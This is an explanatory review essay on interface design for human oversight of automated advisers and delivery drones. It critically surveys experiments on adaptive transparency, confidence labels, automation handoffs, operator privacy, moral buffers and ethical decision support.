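Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, tested their method on people. In an online game, participants searched 15 buildings per mission, choosing light or heavy armour before each one. Light armour took 3 seconds but added a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside. Heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A robot scouted each building and recommended which armour to wear. Participants did not know that its recommendations were right 70% of the time.

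The robot's report came at three transparency levels. The lowest gave the finding and the recommendation, the middle one added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected, and the highest added seven thermal images from inside the building. The images mattered because gunmen were present three times in ten when the robot recommended light armour. Following that recommendation blindly therefore lost 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for ignoring the robot and wearing heavy armour.

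Akash and colleagues modelled each participant as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is "partially observable" because the software can't directly observe the participant's trust or workload, each of which is either high or low. It observes only whether the participant followed the recommendation and how long they took. The next state depends on the current state, the latest recommendation, whether the previous recommendation was right, and the transparency level. After each choice, the software updates its probabilities for the hidden states, then picks the transparency level with the best expected result.

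They fitted the model to 196 people who had played with fixed transparency, and estimated an 87% chance that a participant starts out trusting the robot. In the model, someone with high trust follows the advice 98% of the time, and someone with low trust rejects it more than 99% of the time. If a new participant rejects the first recommendation, the estimated chance of high trust drops from 87% to about 13%, ignoring any change in trust along the way. "Trust" in the model is therefore almost the same as whether the person agreed last time. A participant who studied the images and correctly overruled the robot would get the same trust estimate as one who rejected its advice out of dislike for robots.

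A weight sets how much good decisions matter relative to fast ones. When the two had equal weight, the software never used the highest transparency level, which included images, because the images took too long to study. With 91% or 95% of the weight on good decisions, it showed the images when the participant very probably trusted the robot, to make them check. This is a sensible use of transparency, and it goes against the common idea that explanations are meant to build trust.

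Two more groups, of 100 and 97 people, then played with the adaptive versions. Always showing the images produced the best decisions, and the lower levels produced faster ones. All three adaptive versions fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both decision quality and speed. The version with the 91% weight led to better but slower decisions than a fixed middle level.

That lets engineers trade accuracy against speed, but a fixed middle level of transparency also balances the two. Akash and colleagues do not report an adaptive version that beat the fixed middle level on both measures, so the case for tracking each person's trust is still weak. The participants were also online workers playing for $1.50, with nobody in danger. The adaptive versions sometimes changed transparency rapidly from one building to the next, while the model was built on data from people who had seen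 only fixed levels. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of those changes on trust and workload might not be negligible.

### Learning where to point the operator's eyes

*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for overseeing four delivery drones, the closest published system to the invented case. Its software chooses which icons to highlight using reinforcement learning, which means it tries out actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn a higher score. Each drone has eight icons, for things like battery level, speed and rotor function, so the software has 32 to choose from.

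Training needs far more trials than real people could sit through, so Klößner and colleagues simulate the operator as well. At each step:

1. The simulated drones move on and their readings change.
2. The software highlights some icons, or none.
3. A model of visual attention, which the team had earlier adjusted to this kind of monitoring display, gives the probability that the operator looks at each icon next. The simulation draws one icon at random from those probabilities.
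4. The simulated operator now knows the current value of that icon. Everything else they know stays as it was and gradually goes out of date.

The score is a penalty for the gap between what the operator believes and what is true, weighted by importance. Whether a rotor is on or off has a weight of 100, and the distance to the drone's target has a weight of 1. Each highlight on the screen adds a further 500 to the penalty, to represent distraction and alarm fatigue. Not knowing that a rotor has stopped adds 100 per step, so a highlight that lasts one step is worth showing only if it prevents more than five steps of ignorance. This is the same decision rule as before, except that the software learns when a highlight is worth showing.

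The software often highlighted critical events, such as a failed rotor. In one example, a drone was in dangerous wind while a rotor recovered from a fault. The software highlighted the rotor. The simulated operator looked at the wind icon and then at the rotor, and the software removed the highlight. A fixed rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds might have kept the wind highlighted after the operator had noticed it.

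In other cases the software failed to highlight critical events when it probably should have. Klößner and colleagues explain that this can happen if the penalty is too high or if the attention model predicts that the operator won't look. That prediction would be a terrible reason not to warn the operator about a rotor. A fixed alarm for the few events that can kill someone, with learned highlighting for everything else, would avoid the problem.

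Klößner and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and qualitative, and no real operator has used the learned highlights yet. The simulation also assumes that anyone who looks at an icon knows its value, although the log-keepers Bainbridge described wrote down numbers without noticing them. The rotor icon ranges from off to on, and the score rewards knowing its current value, not how it is changing. A rotor that is weakening but still turning might therefore get no highlight until it stops.

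### How adaptation goes wrong

People can lose track of what the interface is doing. In mode confusion, they act as though a system were in one mode when it is in another. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but one leading explanation was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. The display showed "−3.3" for the angle and "−33" for the descent rate.

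The pilots in that cockpit selected the mode, but an adaptive interface changes it automatically, possibly while the operator is reaching for a button. If the same key acknowledges an alarm in the normal layout and confirms "Fly on" in the emergency layout, an operator will eventually approve a flight over a busy street by accident. The interface can prevent this by giving every control one meaning in all layouts, naming the current mode in a fixed place, announcing each change, and delaying changes while the operator is in the middle of an action. Having few modes also helps, and it leaves the maker with fewer displays to test.

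Misreading the operator is harder to fix, because better sensors only partly help. An operator who freezes in shock may hardly touch the controls, which the software can mistake for low workload and so show more text. A faster pulse may come from climbing stairs rather than from stress. Combining several signals, measuring each person's normal range and returning to a default layout when the signals conflict would reduce these errors. Designers should assume that some errors will remain, and limit the effect of a wrong estimate. An unnecessary line of text takes a few seconds to read, but wrongly removing the risk figure could lead the operator to make the wrong decision. The software should therefore be able to add or emphasise information based on its estimate of the operator's state, but never to remove a safety warning, the main risk figure or the command to land. The operator also needs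 a key that switches the adaptation off.

Even a correct layout change can slow practised operators, because they find gauges by position rather than by reading labels. The problem is worst for emergency layouts because operators see them so rarely. The weakening-rotor screen might appear once a year, for 30 seconds. Bainbridge advises keeping some sources permanently available. The map, thrust gauge and landing command should therefore stay where they are, and the software should change only their brightness or fill a space reserved for explanations. Operators should also practise with the emergency layout often enough that it is familiar when they need it.

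A record of an operator's gaze, pulse and reaction times can show when they are tired, ill or distracted. A company that collects this data to adjust a screen can also use it to rank staff or choose whom to dismiss. Pfister cites Amazon, which monitored warehouse workers to assess their performance. Operators who suspect such use may change their behaviour because of the sensors, for example by glancing at every icon in turn, which makes the estimates less accurate.

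Pfister proposes treating privacy as a design requirement from the start, making the requirements reflect the values of different groups, such as workers and managers, and checking continually that the running system respects those values. This is a plan for doctoral research, so nobody knows yet how well it works. More simply, the console can process gaze and pulse data on the spot, keep only the resulting estimate ("workload high") and delete the rest, and the company can commit in the employment contract not to use any of this information for appraisals.

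The simplest way to protect operators' privacy is to collect less data about them. Rotor alarms and thrust thresholds need no data about the operator. Akash and colleagues estimated trust and workload from choices and response times, which an interface can log without a camera or heart monitor. A company that wants to track its operators' eyes and pulse should first have to show that this improves their decisions more than a good fixed display would.

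## Do explanations and adaptation lead to better decisions?

A better display could lead operators to accept more good advice, refuse more bad advice, or both. If a drone falling on a busy street is much worse than a delay to the patient, refusing bad advice matters more. In most experiments so far, extra information has helped people accept good advice but has done little to help them refuse bad advice.

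### Scoring the operator

Researchers usually give people a software adviser that is wrong a known fraction of the time, then record what they do with each recommendation. They use four main measures:

- The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts. A low hit rate means disuse.
- The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator refuses. A low rate means misuse.
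- Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the operator tells right advice from wrong.
- Response bias, written c, is how strongly the operator leans towards agreeing or disagreeing, whatever the quality of the advice. A negative number means a lean towards agreeing.

The last two come from signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

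c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0.

In an invented example, an operator receives 100 pieces of advice, 20 of them wrong. Accepting wrong advice causes 100 units of harm, and refusing right advice causes 1. The table compares the original display with one that adds explanations and one that makes the operator slightly more suspicious.

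| | Original | With explanations | More suspicious operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 68 | 74 | 64 |
| Wrong advice refused, of 20 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 84% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.04 | 1.44 | 1.09 |
| Bias (c) | −0.52 | −0.72 | −0.29 |
| Total harm | 1,012 | 1,006 | 816 |

With explanations, accuracy rises by six points and sensitivity (d′) also rises, even though the operator catches no more errors. d′ rises whenever the hit rate does, so a higher d′ doesn't prove that the operator makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Total harm falls by less than 1%, whereas it would fall from 22 to 16 if both kinds of mistake did 1 unit of harm. The more suspicious operator causes about a fifth less harm than with the original display but is the least accurate of the three, so an experiment that reported only accuracy would rank that operator's display last.

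An operator who refused all 100 recommendations would cause only 80 units of harm. With these levels of harm, the adviser is worth following only if the operator catches all 20 errors. For decisions like this, nobody should install an adviser that is wrong a fifth of the time. Experimenters use such unreliable advisers partly because they need enough errors to analyse. A real adviser would have to be wrong far less often, but operators might then be less ready for its errors.

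All four measures need an answer key, so they can't score a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

### Showing how the software reached its advice

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews experiments that compared different degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Of 1,714 search results, 17 experiments met the review's criteria. About half were military, and the rest included road vehicles, civil aviation and a nuclear plant. Overall, more transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, both for people responding to proposals and for people supervising a system.

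The results varied with the task and with how well the designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. The review's summary records only whether each measure rose, fell or stayed the same, so it can't show whether the gains were large enough to matter. "Performance" also means different things in different experiments, so a display that speeds up good decisions and one that prevents bad decisions both count as improvements.

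In 2024 the same three researchers and a colleague published an experiment on how transparency and complexity affect the situation awareness, workload and performance of 34 navigators using a collision-avoidance system. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, count it among the experiments with experts that have generally supported transparency. They also cite it as a reason for care when decisions are urgent, as the drone operator's are.

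Their own experiment shows in more detail what people do with the extra information. In it, 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions, choosing each time which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could discover them, and the importance of each factor changed from mission to mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. A software adviser recommended one vehicle as Plan A, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B.

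The adviser was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had omitted a condition on the route, miscalculated its effect, or both. At the low transparency level, the display showed how much weight the adviser gave to each of the three criteria. At the high level, it also showed bar charts of the adviser's scores, with a symbol for each condition included and the number of points added or subtracted for it. A participant could catch an error by noticing that a condition on the map was missing from the chart, or that its number on the map differed from the one on the chart.

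Among the participants who saw no other information, higher transparency raised the hit rate from 85% to 91% but made no real difference to the correct rejection rate (72% at the low level, 73% at the high level). Per 100 missions, participants with higher transparency accepted about 68 of the 75 right recommendations instead of 64, and participants refused about 18 of the 25 wrong ones at both levels. With higher transparency, they also decided about a second faster, reported less workload and trusted the adviser more. These results are very close to the invented example.

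The benefit looks even smaller when compared with the practice missions, in which these participants had no adviser and chose the right vehicle 84% of the time. Their accuracy was about 82% with the low-transparency adviser and about 86% with the high-transparency one. The comparison is rough, because there were only 20 practice missions, but it suggests that advice without reasons made people faster without making them more accurate.

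Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled the results of six experiments that used this kind of task. Higher transparency led people to accept correct advice more often, decide faster, report less workload and trust the adviser more. It did not help them refuse wrong advice, and it increased their bias towards agreeing. Because all six experiments come from one research group and use nearly the same task, they are good evidence about that task but weaker evidence about power grids or ships.

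The chart may explain why people don't catch more errors. It usually supports correct advice, so people can accept that advice quickly, but it often supports wrong advice too, because it displays the same faulty calculation. It may put a green border around the worse vehicle's bar. The only evidence against the advice may be a missing symbol, and people are bad at noticing what is missing, as earlier studies of incomplete fault diagrams also found.

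People may also need practice with a transparent display before it helps them. The two newest of the six experiments found no significant overall gain in sensitivity. In the second of these, participants completed three blocks of 50 missions. Sensitivity did not differ between high and low transparency in the first block, but in the third it was higher with high transparency. A need for practice would be a problem for emergency screens, which most operators would rarely see outside training.

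### Removing the recommendation

If a recommendation makes people check less carefully, designers could leave it out and show only the calculations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students and a similar vehicle task. One group saw no extra information, another saw bar charts of the final scores, and a third saw both the charts and how the software had calculated the scores. Everyone completed one set of missions with recommendations and one set without.

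Participants chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with the software's recommendations and 85% without them. The software recommended the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions, so participants with its advice did slightly better than either the software or participants without advice.

After each mission, participants who saw the charts also judged whether the information in them was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine the information more closely without a recommendation. The difference is statistically significant, but one percentage point is far too small to justify removing a recommendation that improves accuracy by four points.

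The high success rate is more interesting than the difference. About a third of the missions contained an error in the charts, so participants who judged 93% of all missions correctly must have caught at least about four-fifths of the errors. In the 2024 experiment, people rejected less than three-quarters of the wrong advice. Participants in the later experiment may have checked the charts because they knew they would be asked about accuracy. But Gegoff and colleagues also gave them 60 seconds per mission instead of 25, and some of the errors participants caught did not affect the recommendation. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because everyone who saw the charts had to answer the question.

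The design of the charts also affected how quickly people decided. Participants who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 15.7 for those who also saw the calculation. The fuller display was probably faster because it used simple symbols and people did not have to work out where a score came from. This complicates the decision rule for when to show an explanation, which assumes that a longer explanation takes more time. For the drone, "1 in 500" might take longer to assess than "1 in 500: rotor 3 weak, wind light".

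### Showing how confident the software is

A confidence label is much quicker to read than a chart. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%, and the labels were accurate. Each label appeared on half of the missions.

Overall, the participants who saw the labels did no better than those who didn't, although they did pay attention to the labels. When the adviser was highly confident, they accepted 91% of right advice and refused 64% of wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of right advice and refused 74% of wrong advice. The labels changed how willing they were to agree but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Higher transparency did not change this pattern.

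The worst case is a confident error. Only 5 of the 50 highly confident recommendations in each block of 100 missions were wrong, but participants accepted more than a third of the wrong ones. If the drone's planner is confident because a sensor missed something, a confidence label will probably make the operator less likely to catch the mistake.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an in-flight icing adviser. Pilots who saw up-to-date confidence information were less prone to automation bias. However, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and some pilots disagreed with all of it, which would usually have been correct. If such advice were right 60% of the time, the same strategy would do more harm than good, assuming that rejecting correct advice is as bad as accepting wrong advice.

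A confidence label is therefore most useful when it changes what the operator should do. If accepting wrong advice is as harmful as refusing right advice, an operator with nothing else to go on should follow the advice whether it is 60% or 90% likely to be right. If accepting wrong advice is 100 times as harmful, the operator should not follow it in either case. For the drone, "somewhat confident" means little. It would be more useful to show that the risk could be anywhere between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100, and that the planner would recommend landing if the risk were above 1 in 400.

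Confidence ratings also failed to help people steer a simulated ship. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students tried to avoid collisions with help from an adviser that was right about 87% of the time. In the second experiment, half of the participants saw the adviser's confidence, but they neither used the advice better nor steered more safely. Participants also followed the advice less often on harder problems, although the researchers had expected them to follow it more because they needed more help. The adviser made more mistakes on those problems, and participants lost trust in it.

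Explaining the adviser's method beforehand seemed to work better. In the first experiment, 72 students learned that the adviser considered the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the collision regulations, which usually favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. They followed its advice more often than participants in an earlier version of the task, who complied 71% of the time. The earlier participants were especially reluctant to turn left, even when that was safer.

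This doesn't isolate the effect of explanation, though, because the new adviser gave different advice as well as a better explanation. The earlier adviser did not take the regulations into account, so students may have followed the new one more because it broke a familiar rule less often. The idea is still attractive for emergencies, because operators can learn the adviser's method in training, when they have time to read. Drone operators who already knew that the planner considers only listed landing sites would not have to discover this in the 30 seconds they have.

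### Letting the operator choose

People who ask an adaptable interface for more detail might read it more carefully than people who always see it. The 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues tested this, again with the vehicle task and an adviser that was right 80% of the time. In the first, 73 students chose low or high transparency before seeing each recommendation. In the second, 88 students started with low transparency and could switch to high with one click.

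Letting participants choose the level of transparency did not improve their decisions in either experiment, compared with fixing it at low or high. In the first experiment, the hit rate was 88% with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% when participants could choose. Correct rejection rates did not differ significantly. Participants reported more workload when they could choose in the first experiment, but not in the second.

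Participants asked for the details less than half the time, even though the charts appeared instantly and did not clutter the screen. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it and 12 always did. People chose it more often for missions they thought were hard. Those missions were probably harder to begin with, so the result can't show how much the charts helped when people opened them.

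In the first experiment, higher stakes did not significantly affect how often participants asked for the charts. The screen labelled each mission as low or high risk, and mistakes on high-risk missions cost participants more of their bonus. They asked for the charts on 37% of low-risk missions and 40% of high-risk ones. The danger of a drone crashing into a street might have a stronger effect than the risk of losing part of a payment of up to 30 Australian dollars. In an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same kind of bonus, however, people did check more when the risk was higher.

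On this evidence, designers should show critical facts on the screen from the start rather than rely on operators to press a button for them when it matters. Here, those facts are the 1 in 500 figure and that the planner evaluated only one landing site. The planner's full calculation can go behind a "why?" button.

Adaptive transparency, where software chooses the transparency level, has not done much better than adaptable transparency, where the operator chooses it. Neither has yet clearly outperformed a good fixed display. When Akash and colleagues let software choose the level, none of their versions beat a fixed middle level on both speed and decision quality.

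### Handing over control

Adaptive interfaces can also shift tasks between the operator and the computer. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 24 Army aviators performed four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. They put out warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced the fuel in two tanks. The software could take over a task when their estimated workload was too high and give one back when it was too low.

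The researchers had written the scenario, so they could estimate the aviators' workload with a model that calculated how demanding each combination of tasks should be. They did not use heart or eye measurements, which they considered too unreliable for now. The model let them study handoffs separately from the problem of measuring an operator's workload, but a real system would make more mistakes about when to step in.

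Each aviator completed a 10-minute session in each of four conditions. In the voluntary conditions, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the aviator decided whether to make it. In the forced conditions, the software moved tasks back and forth automatically. The transparent display had an extra panel with the workload estimate, the limits that triggered a handoff and some settings the aviator could change. The opaque display had only the switches.

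Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency raised workload, that voluntary handoffs improved the calibration of trust, and that an opaque display with voluntary handoffs worked best overall. They recommend it as the default for Army aviation, with explanations on demand or in training and forced takeovers only in emergencies. The averages in their own report support only part of this:

| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
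|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking time on fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Aviators with the transparent display scored much better on multitasking and on projection, which means foreseeing what comes next, although according to the report's summary they did worse on both. Their self-rated workload was practically the same. The claim about workload comes from a statistical test that combines ten measures, including task scores and pupil size, and can show that two conditions differ but not which is better. Unless the report's scores are mislabelled, the transparent display with voluntary handoffs looks at least as good as the recommended combination.

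The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. They improved comprehension with both displays, and the aviators also scored better on the radio task. But the questions may explain part of the improvement in comprehension, because one was about which tasks the computer had recently taken over, and people remember this better when they made the decision themselves.

Vogl and colleagues go too far in treating less looking at an automated task as a sign of better-calibrated trust. Calibration means that trust matches reliability, and they kept the automation's reliability the same throughout. An aviator who stops watching a system that is only 80% reliable might trust it appropriately or be complacent. The trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between voluntary and forced handoffs.

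All four conditions used adaptive automation, so the experiment can help designers choose between kinds of handoff, but it can't show whether adaptation is better than leaving the same tasks with the operator throughout.

### Why the results differ

Inexperience explains some of the difference, but probably not much. Most participants in the vehicle and ship experiments were students, and the vehicle experiments showed that they were still learning, whereas the Army aviators averaged about 2,600 flight hours. But according to Tatasciore and colleagues, experiments with experts in nuclear control, ship navigation and the supervision of automated driving have mostly favoured transparency too. They add that experts often monitor a whole system and step in when needed, instead of answering one proposal after another. Adding transparency throughout a control room can also change who does what,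 which makes its effects harder to predict.

The number of tasks is probably more important. The students choosing vehicles had nothing else to do, so they could give the charts their full attention. For an operator with a fleet of drones, reading the charts takes attention away from other tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues note from earlier work that extra tasks or severe time pressure still harm people's use of advice when the system is transparent. The small gains from the vehicle experiments may therefore shrink or disappear for the drone operator. The Army experiment is closer to this situation, but its mixed results make it a poor guide to how much the gains might shrink.

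The experiments also measure different things. In the vehicle task, each recommendation is right or wrong, so researchers can count the errors that people catch. In the Army task, no single moment is the right one to hand over the radio, so the researchers used task scores, eye movements and questionnaires. Someone can track very well which tasks are automated and still accept bad advice, so a result about handoffs doesn't settle whether to explain a recommendation, even though the word "transparency" appears in both kinds of study.

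The form an error takes may matter most. In the vehicle task, the extra information was the adviser's own calculation, and people had to compare it with the map to find the mistake. In the experiment by Akash and colleagues, the thermal images gave participants evidence they could judge for themselves, and always showing the images led to the best decisions. This fits the idea behind ecological displays, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

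The interface could do part of the comparison for the operator. If the drone's map shows strong gusts over the busy street and the planner has not included them, the interface can print "Not included in the risk: gusts over the street" next to the 1 in 500. The operator then no longer has to notice a missing symbol. This works only when the system has the missing information. If an ambulance is parked beside the field and only the operator knows about it, the interface cannot flag the omission.

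## Can an interface support ethical judgement?

Sensors can't measure how much a patient's wait should count against a stranger's risk of death, so the drone operator would still have to decide this even if the interface flagged that gusts were missing from the planner's risk figure and the planner corrected it.

The rotor decision is ethical as well as technical, because whoever makes it puts a burden on one group to spare another. Choosing the route that uses less battery is only technical if both routes are equally safe and fast, because nobody is worse off. Two well-informed people can disagree about the rotor decision without either having made a mistake. An interface can show the operator what they disagree about, though it can't settle the disagreement.

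### One score or several people

The simplest display gives each option one score. The planner in the earlier example counted the patient's delay as 1 unit of harm and a fall as 600, and added 0.5 for a late delivery. Its screen might show "Fly on: 1.2. Land: 1.5. Lower is better." An operator can read this in two seconds and would choose to fly on.

The score does not show the weight of 600, which somebody at the company chose. It also does not show that the total includes the company's interest in punctuality, alongside the patient's health and the lives of passers-by.

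The operator can't see how the risk is spread, either. Suppose a drone would kill exactly one person if it fell. If it flies over a street with 200 people, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 100,000. If it flies over a roof where two builders are working, each builder faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. The chance of a death is 1 in 500 in both cases, so the score is the same. Some people would say the roof is worse because two people carry all of the risk, and others that only the chance of a death matters. A planner that adds up expected harm has the second view built in.

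The interface could instead list what each option means for each group:

| | Land in the field | Fly on |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Gets the supplies in 46 minutes | Gets them in 6 minutes, or not at all if the drone falls |
| People in the street | No risk | 1 in 500 chance that the drone falls on the street, possibly 1 in 100 |
| Company | Late delivery | Delivery on time |

This takes longer to read, but the operator can now see that the people in the street gain nothing from the flight. The table also shows that a fact is missing: how soon the patient needs the supplies. If the hospital needs them within an hour, landing does little harm and the dilemma mostly disappears, but if it needs them within ten minutes, landing could kill the patient. Getting this fact from the hospital would help the operator more than refining the score.

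Scores do have the advantage of giving the same answer whenever the figures are the same. Two operators reading the table might decide differently, and a patient's wait would then depend on who was on shift. The table isn't neutral either, because a designer chose its rows. It has no row for the patients waiting for the other drones in the fleet.

### Moral buffers

A score can also make operators feel that somebody else made the decision. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls this effect a moral buffer. The interface puts a layer between people and the consequences of their actions, and they use it to distance themselves ethically from what they do.

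One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but she worries that overworked staff could come to treat its output as the decision and tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support. Another is a military planning tool whose help icon was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks the friendly picture could make it easier to plan people's deaths without thinking about them.

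Cummings's main evidence about distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. She reports that 35% refused when the person was out of sight and 70% when the person was visible. But the 70% figure comes from a version in which participants had to force the person's hand onto a metal plate. When the person was merely in the same room, 60% refused. The difference is still large, but Milgram varied physical distance, not screen design. Cummings doesn't test a moral buffer herself, so her argument is a plausible analogy.

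For the drone, designers could reduce the buffer by writing "people in the street" instead of "ground risk: moderate". They might also show live video of the street, but the drone has no camera in the patient's room, so the operator would see the people in the street and only read about the patient. It would be fairer to describe both sides of the dilemma in equally plain words and use the video only to check how many people are in the street.

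### Accepting responsibility before an override

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed software for armed military robots that blocks uses of force that would break its encoded rules. Their design also includes a "responsibility advisor", which requires an operator to accept responsibility explicitly before overriding one of these rules.

Suppose a drone company forbids flying over a crowded street with a damaged rotor. If the operator ordered the drone to fly on anyway, the screen would display the rule and the risk to people on the street. The order would go through only after the operator confirmed "I accept responsibility for this flight." The operator would then be unlikely to break the rule by accident, or to feel that the computer made the choice.

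Some evidence suggests that people are more careful when they expect to answer for a decision. Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation. They showed less automation bias and performed better overall. But they had to answer for everything they did, including agreeing with the computer, whereas with a responsibility advisor, only operators who override a constraint are asked to justify their decision.

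Requiring confirmation only when an operator overrides a rule against flying on could create a new moral buffer. An operator who accepts the software's recommendation to fly on endangers the same people but doesn't have to sign for it. Cautious operators would learn that agreeing with the software is safer for them. The company could fix this by requiring confirmation for any flight that puts outsiders at unusual risk, whatever the software recommends. It should also keep these confirmations rare, since operators who see one on every flight will click without reading. Confirming a flight also doesn't settle who is to blame if the drone falls.

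### Software personas for safety, ethics and law

An interface can also present the competing concerns separately. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang (2025), in *Runtime Advocates*, describe a system called RAVEN for people who supervise groups of small emergency drones. It uses a language model to play three advisers, a Safety Controller, an Ethical Governor and a Regulatory Auditor. It works in four steps:

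1. The software monitors the drones, the weather, the mission and any restrictions on the airspace.
2. When something significant changes, the language model selects the personas that are relevant. High wind might call up only the Safety Controller.
3. Each selected persona receives the situation and material from its own standards, then produces advice. The Ethical Governor, for example, draws on EU data protection rules and Red Cross codes of conduct.
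4. The language model condenses the advice into a few sentences for the operator.

Hernandez and Cleland-Huang refined the system on 15 scenarios and then evaluated it on three new ones. In one, which resembles the rotor case, a drone carrying a payload has 15% of its battery and five minutes of flight left, and may have to land on a neighbour's lawn. The Safety Controller advised the operator to speed up the delivery or land safely, the two options the operator would be choosing between. The Ethical Governor advised against recording on private property and told the operator to watch for people who needed help. Neither persona's advice compared the value of the delivery with the danger to anyone on the ground.

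The personas did expose a real conflict in another scenario, where the Ethical Governor recommended switching the cameras off to protect privacy and the Regulatory Auditor recommended recording to keep evidence. An operator should know about that disagreement. But the personas don't respond to each other's arguments, and the final two-sentence summary could easily hide the conflict because it has little room for two opposing views.

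Hernandez and Cleland-Huang have not yet tried the system with operators and say they can't claim that it is useful to operators. So far, it shows that software can generate separate advice on safety, ethics and law, but the operator in the rotor case needs advice on how to choose when these conflict.

### Settling the values before the flight

Value-based requirements engineering moves that choice to the design stage. Engineers ask the people a system affects what they care about, then turn the answers into requirements they can check. Pfister starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, some of which oppose each other, such as security and self-direction. Whittle and colleagues earlier used the list to record why a requirement exists as well as what the system must do. Pfister wants to extend the method to how a system should act in high-risk situations,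 and to help people rank their conflicting values.

For the drone, the company could consult hospitals, residents and operators and arrive at a rule like this:

- If the patient needs the supplies within 10 minutes, fly on as long as the risk of a fall on a busy street is below 1 in 200.
- If the patient can wait an hour, land.

The first line implies that a fall is 200 times as bad as a delay for a patient in immediate danger. Residents can object to that number before anybody is hurt, which they could not do during a 30-second emergency. With the rule, the operator would also not have to invent a weight under pressure.

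The rule still has to specify which risk estimate to use. The planner's estimate is 1 in 500, but the true risk might be as high as 1 in 100, and the drone passes on the first figure but fails on the second. The choice depends on how cautious the company ought to be with other people's lives. Schwartz's list can help people notice that they disagree about this, but it can't settle who is right. Pfister has no results yet on whether the method produces better rules than an ordinary safety meeting.

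### Experiments on triage and firefighting

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, gave seven Dutch health professionals a simulated pandemic. They had to send each patient to intensive care, to a ward or home, with too few beds for everyone, and patients who waited for a decision got worse. Each participant first sorted 16 patients alone. They then worked with a software agent in three arrangements, which build on designs that some of the same researchers proposed in *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020):

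- **Advice:** the agent made recommendations and the professional made every decision.
- **Divided work:** the agent took the routine patients and left the moral dilemmas to the professional, who could change the division.
- **Supervision:** the agent decided about every patient, using the professional's answers to a questionnaire about their values. The professional could watch but not intervene.

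The agent could explain how confident it was, which facts about the patient mattered, or why it had not chosen another option. The professionals later called these explanations useful, but had rarely read them during the task. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients."

The professionals paid attention to the advice. Many changed their minds when it differed from their first opinion, because they assumed it reflected what doctors generally decide. It actually came from ten non-experts, who had sorted the patients without any shortage of beds. A one-line note on the source of the advice might have helped more than the explanations the professionals skipped.

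Participants felt less responsible as the agent did more. Agreement with "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" averaged about 4.6 out of 5 when the agent advised them and 4.2 when they divided the work with it, and they felt least responsible when they supervised it. None of them felt that filling in the questionnaire gave them control, even though the agent used their answers. These results don't rule out that people can feel responsible for a machine they supervise, because these supervisors couldn't stop the agent, while a drone operator can usually stop the drone.

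The experiment is small, and all participants tried the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The paper's counts of which arrangement people preferred are also inconsistent, although supervision was clearly the least popular. Most importantly, interviews show how people felt about their decisions, not whether they decided well.

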